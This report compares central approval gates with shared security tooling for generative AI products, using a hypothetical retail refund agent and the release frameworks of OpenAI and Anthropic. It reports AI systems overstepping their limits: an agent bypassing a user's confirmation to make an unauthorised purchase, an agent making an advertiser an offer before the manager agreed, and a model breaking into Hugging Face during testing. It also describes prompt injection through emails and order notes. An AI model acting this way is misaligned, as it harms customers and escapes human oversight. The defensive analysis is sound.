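# Organisational models for AI security teams: shared tools and central review

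## Two ways for a security team to work with AI developers

A generative AI security team protects an organisation's generative AI systems from attacks, data leaks and damaging mistakes. These systems are software built on models that produce text, code or images. The team can build tools, tests and safe components that developers use on their own, or it can review each release and decide whether it may go ahead. Most large organisations do some of both. Microsoft reviews releases and also publishes testing tools, and Amazon Web Services combines a mandatory security review with security help inside its teams. The balance between the two affects how fast products reach customers, how much harm they do and who is responsible for that harm.

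### What the team protects

The most visible part is applications, such as a chatbot on a company's website or a tool that summarises documents. Some applications are agents, in which a model picks actions and carries them out through other software, such as sending an email or changing a database record. The developers who build and run an application are its product team. The less visible part is the models beneath the applications, along with the data, code and computing clusters of the research team, the people who train, modify or experiment with models. An intruder there can steal a model or tamper with the data that shapes it. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, includes such tampering and supply-chain weaknesses in its 2026 top ten for applications built on large language models.

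AI products have ordinary software flaws as well as new ones. Microsoft's red team, a group of specialists who attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses, has tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a video-processing service with an outdated media component that let an attacker upload a crafted file and potentially reach internal resources. The model played no part in the flaw, and the remedy was the familiar one of updating the component and isolating it from the network.

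### Why older practice fits these systems badly

The same input usually triggers a conventional security flaw every time, so developers can confirm a fix by repeating the test. With generative models, one repeat may not be enough because their output can vary between runs on identical input. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by giving each of 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as retail refunds. Software checked the resulting database records and failed any attempt that left a wrong, missing or extra change. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

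Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this inconsistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of repeated runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that handles the same request correctly in six runs out of ten scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time, because the formula doesn't measure correctness. A reviewer who watches the six-in-ten agent once learns very little about how it will do on the next run.

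Untrusted text causes a different problem, prompt injection, in which text in a model's input, often inside a document or email, makes the model act against its operator's wishes. It resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart, but a language model enforces no boundary between the developer's instructions and a stranger's email. It receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. For that reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the attack may never have a complete fix.

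Resistance to prompt injection has still improved a good deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that drew 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Later, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. An attacker can make many more than 15 attempts through a public mailbox.

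Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners still put prompt injection first in OWASP's 2026 list, although it would not make the top ten by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams fight injection hard, so few clean attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but there would be equally few recorded incidents if attackers had found easier methods, and incident counts cannot show which explanation is correct.

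A security team's approval of a finished product may also go out of date within months, because the underlying model can change. A product team often rents its model from a provider and reaches it over the internet at a fixed address. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers alter the model and its safety policies without changing that address, and an application can then lose accuracy, refuse requests it used to accept, or return output that other software cannot read. Providers also withdraw models, with notice ranging from two weeks to a year. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) traced code changes in public repositories and estimated that 82% of moves away from a withdrawn model came after the shutdown date, though human coders classed only 40% of these late moves as repairs to a product in use. About 8% of all genuine moves involved a silent failure, such as a dog-breed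 identifier that always answered "Golden Retriever".

### The support agent

In a hypothetical example that combines these problems, an online retailer builds a support agent that reads customer email and can issue refunds. When an email arrives, the agent's software combines it with the company's instructions and refund policy and sends everything to a rented model. The model can request an order record, write a reply, or call the payment system with an order number and an amount. The software carries out these requests within the permissions the product team has granted, and no employee reads the email first.

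A good deal could go wrong:

- A stranger hides an instruction in an email, and the agent refunds an order that nobody returned.
- The agent puts one customer's address or order history into a reply to another.
- It refunds the wrong order, pays twice, or tells the customer that the money is on its way without calling the payment system.
- It approves a request on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday.
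- It invents a returns policy, or promises compensation that only a manager may offer.
- It has more permissions than the job needs, so that anyone who fools it can also cancel orders or change account details.
- Someone floods the mailbox, and the retailer's bill for the model climbs.
- The provider updates the model, and the behaviour that the product team tested last month shifts.

The excess permissions are an example of what OWASP calls excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion for that edition, so the rise reflects more than practitioners' worry. David C suggests gauging the danger by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He also passes on a design rule that a model processing a party's text should have only that party's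 privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the support agent, because no stranger who writes to the retailer may issue a refund. The retailer has to accept some risk or redesign the agent.

Several of the failures can happen without an attacker. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces and found that they passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult but 61.3% of those that required discretion and fairness. In one task, an agent at a television station had to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. In two of three runs, it offered an advertiser replacement airtime before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email.

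### The enabling function and central review

In central review, one security or governance team examines releases from across the organisation and operates an approval gate, which a release cannot pass until someone outside the team that built it approves it. The support agent's developers would submit a description of the agent and its permissions, answer questions, perhaps have the red team attack the agent, and wait for a decision. Reviewers can sort releases into risk tiers, so that releases that could cause similar harm face the same requirements. An agent with access to money would then get closer attention than a tool that drafts meeting notes.

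An enabling function is a security team whose main output is tools, tests, defaults and advice that other teams use themselves. The product team still decides when to release. The security team might supply guardrails, which are controls that check or limit a model's inputs, its outputs or an agent's actions while the system runs. A cap on the size of a refund is a guardrail. Guardrails that the security team runs centrally for many applications form a guardrail service. The security team can also provide reusable test cases, which are recorded attacks or expectations that any team can run against its own system, and secure defaults, which are ready-made components, templates or environments that are safe unless someone deliberately changes them. It can also train a security champion, a member of a product team who handles that team's security questions.

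Organisations tend towards this second model because they have few security staff relative to developers. In *Team Topologies for Security*, Platt and Pais cite surveys that found at most one security specialist for every 100 developers. At that ratio, central review requires one specialist to review the work of a hundred people. An enabling function spreads the specialist's knowledge further, but a product team can ignore a tool more easily than a reviewer's refusal.

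"Enabling" has a narrower meaning in Team Topologies, a scheme by Matthew Skelton and Manuel Pais for organising software teams. Its *Key Concepts* lists four types of team. Stream-aligned teams deliver value to customers and own the outcomes, much as product teams do here. Complicated-subsystem teams handle components that need rare expertise. An enabling team teaches other teams a skill and then withdraws. A platform team runs a lasting internal product that other teams use by themselves. In *Team Topologies*, a guide from the software company Atlassian, Buchanan expects a team to stop needing an enabling team's help after a few weeks or so.

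In an interview with DX, *Team Topologies approach to platform teams vs. enabling teams*, Pais agreed that platform work resembles an internal product and enabling work resembles internal consulting, provided that nobody comes to depend on the consultants. He said one team can do both, but this can go wrong when an expert has to stop teaching a product team to deal with a platform problem. Pais has also softened the book's view that enabling teams should be short-lived. After studying an online retailer whose data-science leads kept looking for skill gaps across the company, he and his colleagues began to call such lasting groups "structural" enabling teams. AI security seems to suit this kind of team because the attacks that developers must learn about keep changing.

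"Enabling function" here covers both the teaching and the platform work, because in both cases the product team still decides whether to release. The difference matters in practice because developers who have learned to test for prompt injection can keep doing so without the security team, while an application that sends every email through a guardrail service depends on that service every day.

### Three things called gates

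Developers use the word "gate" for three different controls, and the support agent could have all three. Before launch, a security reviewer outside the product team studies the agent and approves or rejects it. Each time a developer changes the agent's instructions, the automated build process sends the agent 50 recorded injection emails and blocks the change if any of them produces a refund. Once the agent is live, an employee must approve any refund above a set amount.

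Only the reviewer's decision is an approval gate as the term is used here. The test in the build process is an automated check that blocks a failing change without a human decision. The employee's click confirms a single action and does not approve the release as a whole.

Real systems mix controls such as automated checks, approval gates and user confirmations. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes "compatibility gates", automated checks that test a model update against safety and performance standards and block it if it violates them. The proposal then requires a review before adoption, which is an approval gate if the reviewer sits outside the product team. Confirmations have their own ways of failing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. Evidence that one of these controls works or fails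 therefore does not carry over to the others.

### Speed, risk and accountability

Central review and an enabling function can be compared on three measures. One is speed, the time from a finished change to its use by customers. That time includes days in a reviewer's queue and the hours a product team spends running tests and fixing the problems they find. Software organisations already track a similar measure, lead time for changes, which Buchanan defines as the time a code change takes to get into production. For a research team, which may release nothing, the relevant delay is the wait before an experiment can start.

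Rabanser and colleagues measure risk with a classical formula, multiplying the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations. They weight severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If one version of the support agent makes a minor error in 10% of cases and another makes a grave one in 2.5%, both score 0.025, though few retailers would consider them equally acceptable. Because an average can easily hide rare, severe failures, the researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score and set a hard constraint against any decline in it. The share of releases that cause a failure in production is a simpler statistic, but it hides severity even more, because it counts a garbled greeting the same as an emptied refund account.

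Accountability concerns the risk owner, the person who answers for any harm that happens despite the controls. With prompt injection, some risk always remains. Finding a weakness, fixing it and owning the remaining risk are separate jobs. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to develop fixes. For the support agent, the risk owner could be the head of customer service who asked for it, the manager of the product team, or the reviewer who approved it. An arrangement does well on accountability if the retailer has named the risk owner before the first bad refund and that person has the authority to change the agent or switch it off.

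## How an approval gate works and what it can catch

The retailer has named a risk owner for its support agent and wants someone outside the product team to approve the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they use to decide whether to release a new AI model. Those rules address far more serious harms than a mistaken refund, but the steps are much the same, and a retailer can borrow several of them.

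### From trigger to second review

The process starts with a trigger, the rule that determines which releases need approval. The retailer's rule might cover any application that can move money or read customer records, which would include the support agent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only employees will use it. It also covers changes that make an earlier assessment out of date, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). An advisory group settles unclear cases. If product teams settled them, a team in a hurry would have an incentive to decide that its own release needed no review.

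The team then submits a description of the release and supporting evidence. For the support agent, the description would cover what it reads, which model it uses, which tools it can call and with what permissions, and how an employee can switch it off. The evidence might be the results from the 50 recorded injection emails, a few hundred sample replies and a red team's report. OpenAI's Safeguards Report is a good template for connecting the description to the evidence. It lists each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well they work, the remaining risk and any gaps in the information. In the retailer's version, one row would list the refund cap as a safeguard against the email with a hidden instruction. Another would cover an unannounced change to the rented model. If the team has nothing to write in that row, the reviewer has found a problem before looking at the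 agent.

Good test results don't rule out later problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, treats one round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model. Attackers also improve, so if the retailer's agent resists 50 recorded emails, that doesn't show it will resist new ones.

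A human reviewer can find problems that no test was designed to detect. Suppose none of the 50 emails produces a refund, but the reviewer reads the list of permissions and sees that the agent can refund any order to any bank card. The retailer's policy only requires refunds to the card that paid, for orders that belong to the person writing in. The tests checked whether the agent would misuse its permission, so they could not show that the permission was broader than necessary. Once the team limits the agent to the refunds the policy requires, a hidden instruction that the model follows can do far less damage.

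Other discoveries depend on knowing how the company works. For example, customers might be able to add a delivery note when they place an order, and the agent might see that note when it looks the order up. A stranger could then put an instruction in the note and send an innocent email, and a team that tested only emails would miss this attack. Developers can turn a discovery like this into a test so that reviewers don't have to find the problem again. Reviewers are much worse at noticing inconsistent behaviour by the agent, which only repeated runs expose.

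The decision can be yes, no, or yes with conditions. OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different form of release. The support agent's reviewer might approve it on condition that the payment system rejects any refund above $100 and any refund to a new card. The payment system would enforce those conditions automatically, whereas a promise to "monitor refunds closely" depends on someone finding time to do it.

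Anthropic released a model on conditions like these in 2026. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic did the same for the 5.1 versions. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the model would have had to either withhold it from everyone or offer its riskiest abilities to everyone.

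Sooner or later a team will need to release something before a review can finish. For example, a provider might give the retailer two weeks' notice that it is withdrawing the agent's model. An exception route lets a named senior person approve the replacement for, say, 30 days with a lower refund cap. The exception needs an expiry date, because otherwise it becomes the normal way to launch. OpenAI's fast track is for a different kind of emergency. If a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, the advisory group can process a report urgently, which shortens the review without skipping it.

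The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision a year later. It should include the version the reviewer saw, the evidence, the conditions, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. The retailer could note that its approval assumes a $100 cap, a particular model and no access to customers' account settings. An employee who wants to raise the cap six months later can then see that the approval doesn't cover the change.

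The retailer can also use those assumptions to decide when to hold a second review. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its assessment if the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, perhaps because further training has changed the model's capabilities, new integrations have raised the risk, or a serious incident has occurred. Every six months, it also considers whether the assessments of its most capable models need updating. A scheduled review is especially useful for the support agent, because its rented model can change without notice.

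### The case for an outside decision

Developers who have spent months on the support agent and promised it in time for the holidays will be tempted to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably. The argument for a gate is that a reviewer with no stake in the launch date will interpret it more objectively. For that to work, the reviewer must be free of the team's deadline pressure and able to find what the team missed.

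Internal reviewers are usually only partly free from pressure, because they and the product team answer, a few levels up, to the same executives, who can replace an awkward reviewer or reorganise the reviewers' department. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over such a reorganisation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains. The rules for outside reviewers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrate what fuller independence requires. No internal security team could meet these rules, which bar a reviewing organisation from having any financial interest in Anthropic and its reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

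An independent reviewer may still miss the same faults as the developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product team overlooks 20% of serious faults and the reviewer overlooks half. If the two sets of oversights are unrelated, 10% of serious faults get past both. But reviewers often see more of the product team's documents than of the system itself. They can spot a fact that the team recorded but didn't recognise as important, such as the refund permission. A fault that the team never knew about won't be in the documents, and if most faults are like that, the share that gets past both rises towards 20%. The retailer can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewer a working copy of the agent and the live permission settings.

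Central reviewers can also catch problems that span several products. Three teams might each build an agent that can refund an order, each with a sensible cap, and none of them would notice that a customer could claim for the same order three times. Someone who had reviewed all three agents might notice it. However, because reviewers cover many products, they know each one less well than its developers do. The support agent's team will know that customers tend to forward long email threads full of old order numbers and that the agent sometimes picks the wrong one, but a reviewer with a dozen other products to examine probably won't.

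Approval gates also let people judge risks that nobody has yet written a test for. But these judgements are hard to check, and checking them gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. The company had already committed to publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by such models, so that it would not have to rely on that judgement alone. Two careful reviewers could disagree about a case like this and have no test score to settle it.

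The case for an approval gate is strongest when a release is irreversible. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall or repair the copies. Monitoring and quick fixes can make a hasty launch tolerable for other products, but here they come too late. The published weights also stay the same, which weakens another common complaint about gates, that reviewers judge a version that soon changes. However, strangers can train their own copies further, so reviewers also have to consider what the model could become. Similarly, testers under OpenAI's framework try to approximate what the most capable attackers could get out of a model.

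Most products are more like the support agent, which the retailer can switch off in a minute and whose instructions may change every week. The ways large models are deployed also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, on 29 September, added an appendix to the model's system card (its published safety account) to cover a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI could not have learned everything about those agents by reviewing the model alone. For the retailer, the refund permission most deserves a gate, since money sent to a thief is seldom recovered. The tone of the agent's replies can be corrected the next morning, so holding it for a reviewer would mostly add delay.

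### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide on releases

OpenAI's framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area a model can reach a High level of capability, at which it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, or a Critical level, at which it could open up a new route. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report and describe the safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides.

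The advisory group can't hold up a release by itself, or "filibuster", in OpenAI's word. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and may decide without its participation. A committee of the board can demand information and review the chief executive's decisions, which the board can reverse. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as also having the authority to delay a release until it has resolved its safety concerns. If the board does nothing, the final decision rests with the chief executive, who is outside the team that built the model but surely feels pressure to launch it.

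In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, and concluded that they were sufficient. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Safety overview* include stricter isolation of the model and encryption of the copies saved during training. This is good evidence that a laboratory's rules can delay a flagship model, but weaker evidence that the final approval was right, because the company that judged the protections also wanted to sell Astra.

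OpenAI announced in the same month that it was rewriting the framework. It had already stated in the existing version that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. When the company declared Astra's safeguards sufficient in September, it still cited the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, organises its decisions around a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly available models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described. Anthropic's experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send their decision to the board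 and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic can release a new model before the next report, but it publishes a separate risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Anthropic may want to argue that a model is acceptable partly because rival systems already make the world riskier and its own model adds comparatively little risk. If that argument plays a major role, the two executives cannot decide alone, and the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is a stronger check than a power to reverse a decision, because the plan cannot go ahead if the board says nothing.

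The rule exists because Anthropic changed its mind about what a gate should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do useful safety research. The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't remove a danger that its competitors also create. But it also lets the race to launch influence a decision that the gate was meant to protect from that pressure. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable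 safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

Both laboratories have started to bring in outsiders. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewer. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving it. Their comments may therefore arrive after the decision, though Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

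In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. As in the retailer's review, access matters because an assessor who sees only what the company selects is likely to share its blind spots.

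### How gates give way

A launch date can weaken a review without anyone overruling the reviewers. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its preparedness team rehearsed the safety tests for weeks so that it could start as soon as it received the model. The company therefore had a launch date before the testers had the final version. In Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative says that top executives fully supported the team, knew that time would be tight, and agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

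The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let the testers reject a model without cancelling the launch. A retailer could do the same by keeping last month's support agent ready. A fallback doesn't help much with a result that is puzzling rather than alarming, which takes time to investigate.

Companies can also fall short of their own rules and then change them. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, it said. The delay seems harmless. More worryingly, some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests without these techniques can make a model look less capable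 than it is, and a reviewer who trusted the results could approve it for the wrong reason. Anthropic considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. Outsiders could not easily have discovered these lapses, so the disclosure counts in the company's favour.

The most serious failure involved a model that had not reached a release decision. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing it. According to Constantin's report on the breach, OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI later said that the safeguards it already used for released products would probably have prevented the incident. Those safeguards protected customers from models that had passed the gate, but OpenAI had not applied them to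 the dangerous model its research team was running.

OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its more capable models. Constantin reports that the monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing power needed. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. Research teams would then have to provide evidence long before there was a product to release.

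## What review queues cost and whether they reduce failures

An approval gate delays releases even when the reviewers decide well. Reviewing the retailer's support agent might take half a day, but the agent could wait weeks for its turn if other teams have already submitted releases. That wait is fairly easy to estimate, but it is much harder to establish how many failures the review prevents.

### How a queue grows

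The simplest model has one reviewing team, which takes submissions in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, and reviews vary in length, with many short ones and a few long ones. If the team can complete μ reviews a week and receives λ submissions a week, the average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

provided that λ is smaller than μ. The time depends on the team's spare capacity, so a team that loses half its spare capacity takes twice as long to reach decisions. Suppose the retailer's reviewers can complete 10 reviews a week:

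| Submissions per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

A review takes half a working day on average, so at 9.9 submissions a week almost all of the ten weeks is spent waiting. Going from 9.5 to 9.9 adds four submissions every ten weeks and delays everyone by about two months. Reviewers can't save idle hours from quiet weeks for busy ones, so the surplus from a busy week carries over. A team with plenty of slack soon clears it, but a team at 99% of capacity may still be working through it when the next busy week comes.

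To derive the formula, let ρ = λ/μ, the fraction of time that the reviewers are busy. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of finding exactly n open cases is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, so the average number of open cases is ρ/(1 − ρ). By Little's law, a general result about queues, this average equals the arrival rate λ multiplied by the average time W. Dividing ρ/(1 − ρ) by λ gives W = 1/(μ − λ).

If the retailer uses rules to divert the less dangerous half of its 9.9 weekly submissions to automated checks, the reviewers receive 4.95 a week. The average time falls from ten weeks to a fifth of a week, or one working day, provided the remaining cases are no harder on average than the original mix. If the diverted cases were the easy ones, the team might complete only 6 reviews a week, and the average time would be about one week. The diverted cases would then have made up only a sixth of the reviewers'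 workload, but removing them would still have cut the average time by about 90%. Hiring could achieve much the same. A team that could complete 11 reviews a week instead of 10 would decide all 9.9 submissions in 0.9 weeks on average.

Incomplete submissions can also use up reviewers' spare capacity. If eight new submissions arrive each week and reviewers send back one in five of the cases they examine as incomplete, they need to examine ten cases a week to keep up. That is their whole capacity, so the queue will keep growing. A clear list of the evidence reviewers expect might therefore shorten the wait more than adding a reviewer would.

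Real queues differ from the model in several ways. Submissions tend to cluster, for instance before the holidays, which makes waits longer, but waits would be half as long if every review took exactly half a day. Ten weeks is also a long-run average, and a team that started with no backlog would take years to approach it. About one case in 20 takes at least three times the average. When the queue is long, reviewers may skim, and product teams may combine their submissions or stop asking for reviews. The formula is too rough for the retailer to promise anyone a launch date, but in more realistic models, too, delay rises steeply as a team nears full capacity.

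### More code for the same reviewers

Coding agents are adding to reviewers' work. The best data concern pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that another developer normally reviews before they are merged. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's figure of more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026. Most code review doesn't count as an approval gate, because the reviewer is often on the author's own team, but it forms queues in the same way. Teams that finish more code will also send more releases to central reviewers. Amazon Web Services has already had a bottleneck in security review.

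*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output approached the target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and the pull requests had grown larger. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than human reviewers did, and the remaining humans increasingly approved without comment.

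A review queue running at 80% of capacity can't absorb twice the arrivals unless the reviewers change how they work. At this company, reviewers read less and left more to software. The share of changes that developers later reversed or repaired stayed flat. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, human comments may never have prevented many failures, or some faults may not have surfaced yet.

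Reviewers at other firms seem to have reacted the opposite way. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a working paper by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed the activity of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After a firm adopted coding agents, its pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviews took longer. Reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

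Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most overloaded teams rubber-stamp changes, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff adds that bug reports are a poor guide to outages and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined. The two studies' results may also differ because of the target for merged pull requests, which gives reviewers a reason to approve quickly.

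Chen and Stratton also found that in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code. This limits how fast a firm can add review capacity, because a new reviewer has to learn the system first. The same is probably true of AI security reviewers, who need to know what a payment system will accept before they can judge an agent's permission to use it.

The extra code written with AI has produced much less extra software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, attribute the gap to human bottlenecks between writing and release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more AI output is a poor replacement for scarce human work. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate rise in the number of new apps and no rise in total usage. Faster automated checks have not removed the bottleneck either. Using data from the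 build company CircleCI, Confident Commit (2026) reports in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* that by August 2026 builds were succeeding more often and developers were repairing broken ones sooner, but most teams were still not delivering faster.

### Bigger releases and unapproved ones

The support agent's developers change its instructions every week. If each change waits two weeks for a decision, they will soon start combining several in one submission. This reduces the number of submissions but makes each review longer, so the queue may not get much shorter. If the agent starts refunding the wrong orders after launch, the developers also have to work out which of a dozen edits is responsible.

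Paperwork gives teams another reason to combine changes, because they complete it once per submission. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that an engineer at Morgan Stanley counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code. One of the article's three authors runs a company that sells software for tracking changes, and so has an interest in making manual approval look bad, but a process that long would still encourage engineers to combine their edits.

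DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery, expected that more approvals would slow delivery, leading teams to release larger batches less often, and that more of those releases would fail. The survey data in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* supported this. DORA also warns of a vicious circle in which an organisation responds to failures by adding approvals, which make batches larger and lead to further failures.

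Recent data also show larger code changes, but they don't isolate review delay as the cause. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the analytics vendor Faros AI found in 2025 that the average pull request was 154% larger and review took 91% longer in teams that used AI heavily. An AI tool can write a thousand lines as easily as a hundred, so the changes would probably have grown even without review delays.

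Delay can also lead people to avoid review altogether. Suppose the retailer's support staff have 3,000 unanswered emails and the agent is still in the queue. Some of them may paste customers' messages into a chatbot on their personal accounts. The chatbot can't issue refunds, but the retailer has no log of what its staff shared, no agreement with the provider about customers' data, and no chance to test the replies. A product team can avoid review less conspicuously by describing a new agent as a minor update to an old one.

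Unapproved use also makes review look more effective than it is. People who leave the queue shorten the wait for everyone else, and failures of unapproved tools aren't counted among those of reviewed releases. A retailer that compares only approved products would conclude that its reviewers were fast and its AI was safe. It could assess both more accurately by checking expense claims and network records for AI services that nobody submitted for review, and by asking staff, without threat of punishment, why they use them.

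Telemetry offers some indirect evidence that people skip slow reviews. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* also reports a later Faros AI analysis of 22,000 developers, which compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Developers may have skipped reviews because they were impatient or because there were too many pull requests to review. In public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were less likely than human ones to get a review, though the gap had been narrowing. These figures would not include employees' use of personal chatbot accounts, so it remains uncertain how much unapproved AI use is caused by delay.

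### Whether outside approval prevents failures

A retailer might accept the delay if reviewers stopped enough serious failures. DORA's 2019 survey is the best-known evidence that outside approval doesn't do this for ordinary software. Almost 1,000 people answered questions about how their organisations approve and deliver changes. DORA sorted them into four groups by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long they needed to recover from a failure, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an external board or a senior manager. DORA also looked for evidence that more formal approval went with a smaller share of failed changes, and found none.

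The first result follows partly from the method. The survey grouped organisations partly by speed, so a process that adds a month to every change pushes an organisation towards the bottom group even if it does no other harm. The result on failed changes is more relevant to risk, but the survey recorded only one moment in time, and organisations often add approvals after a run of failures. An approval step that cut an organisation's failure rate from very high to average would appear to have no effect in such data.

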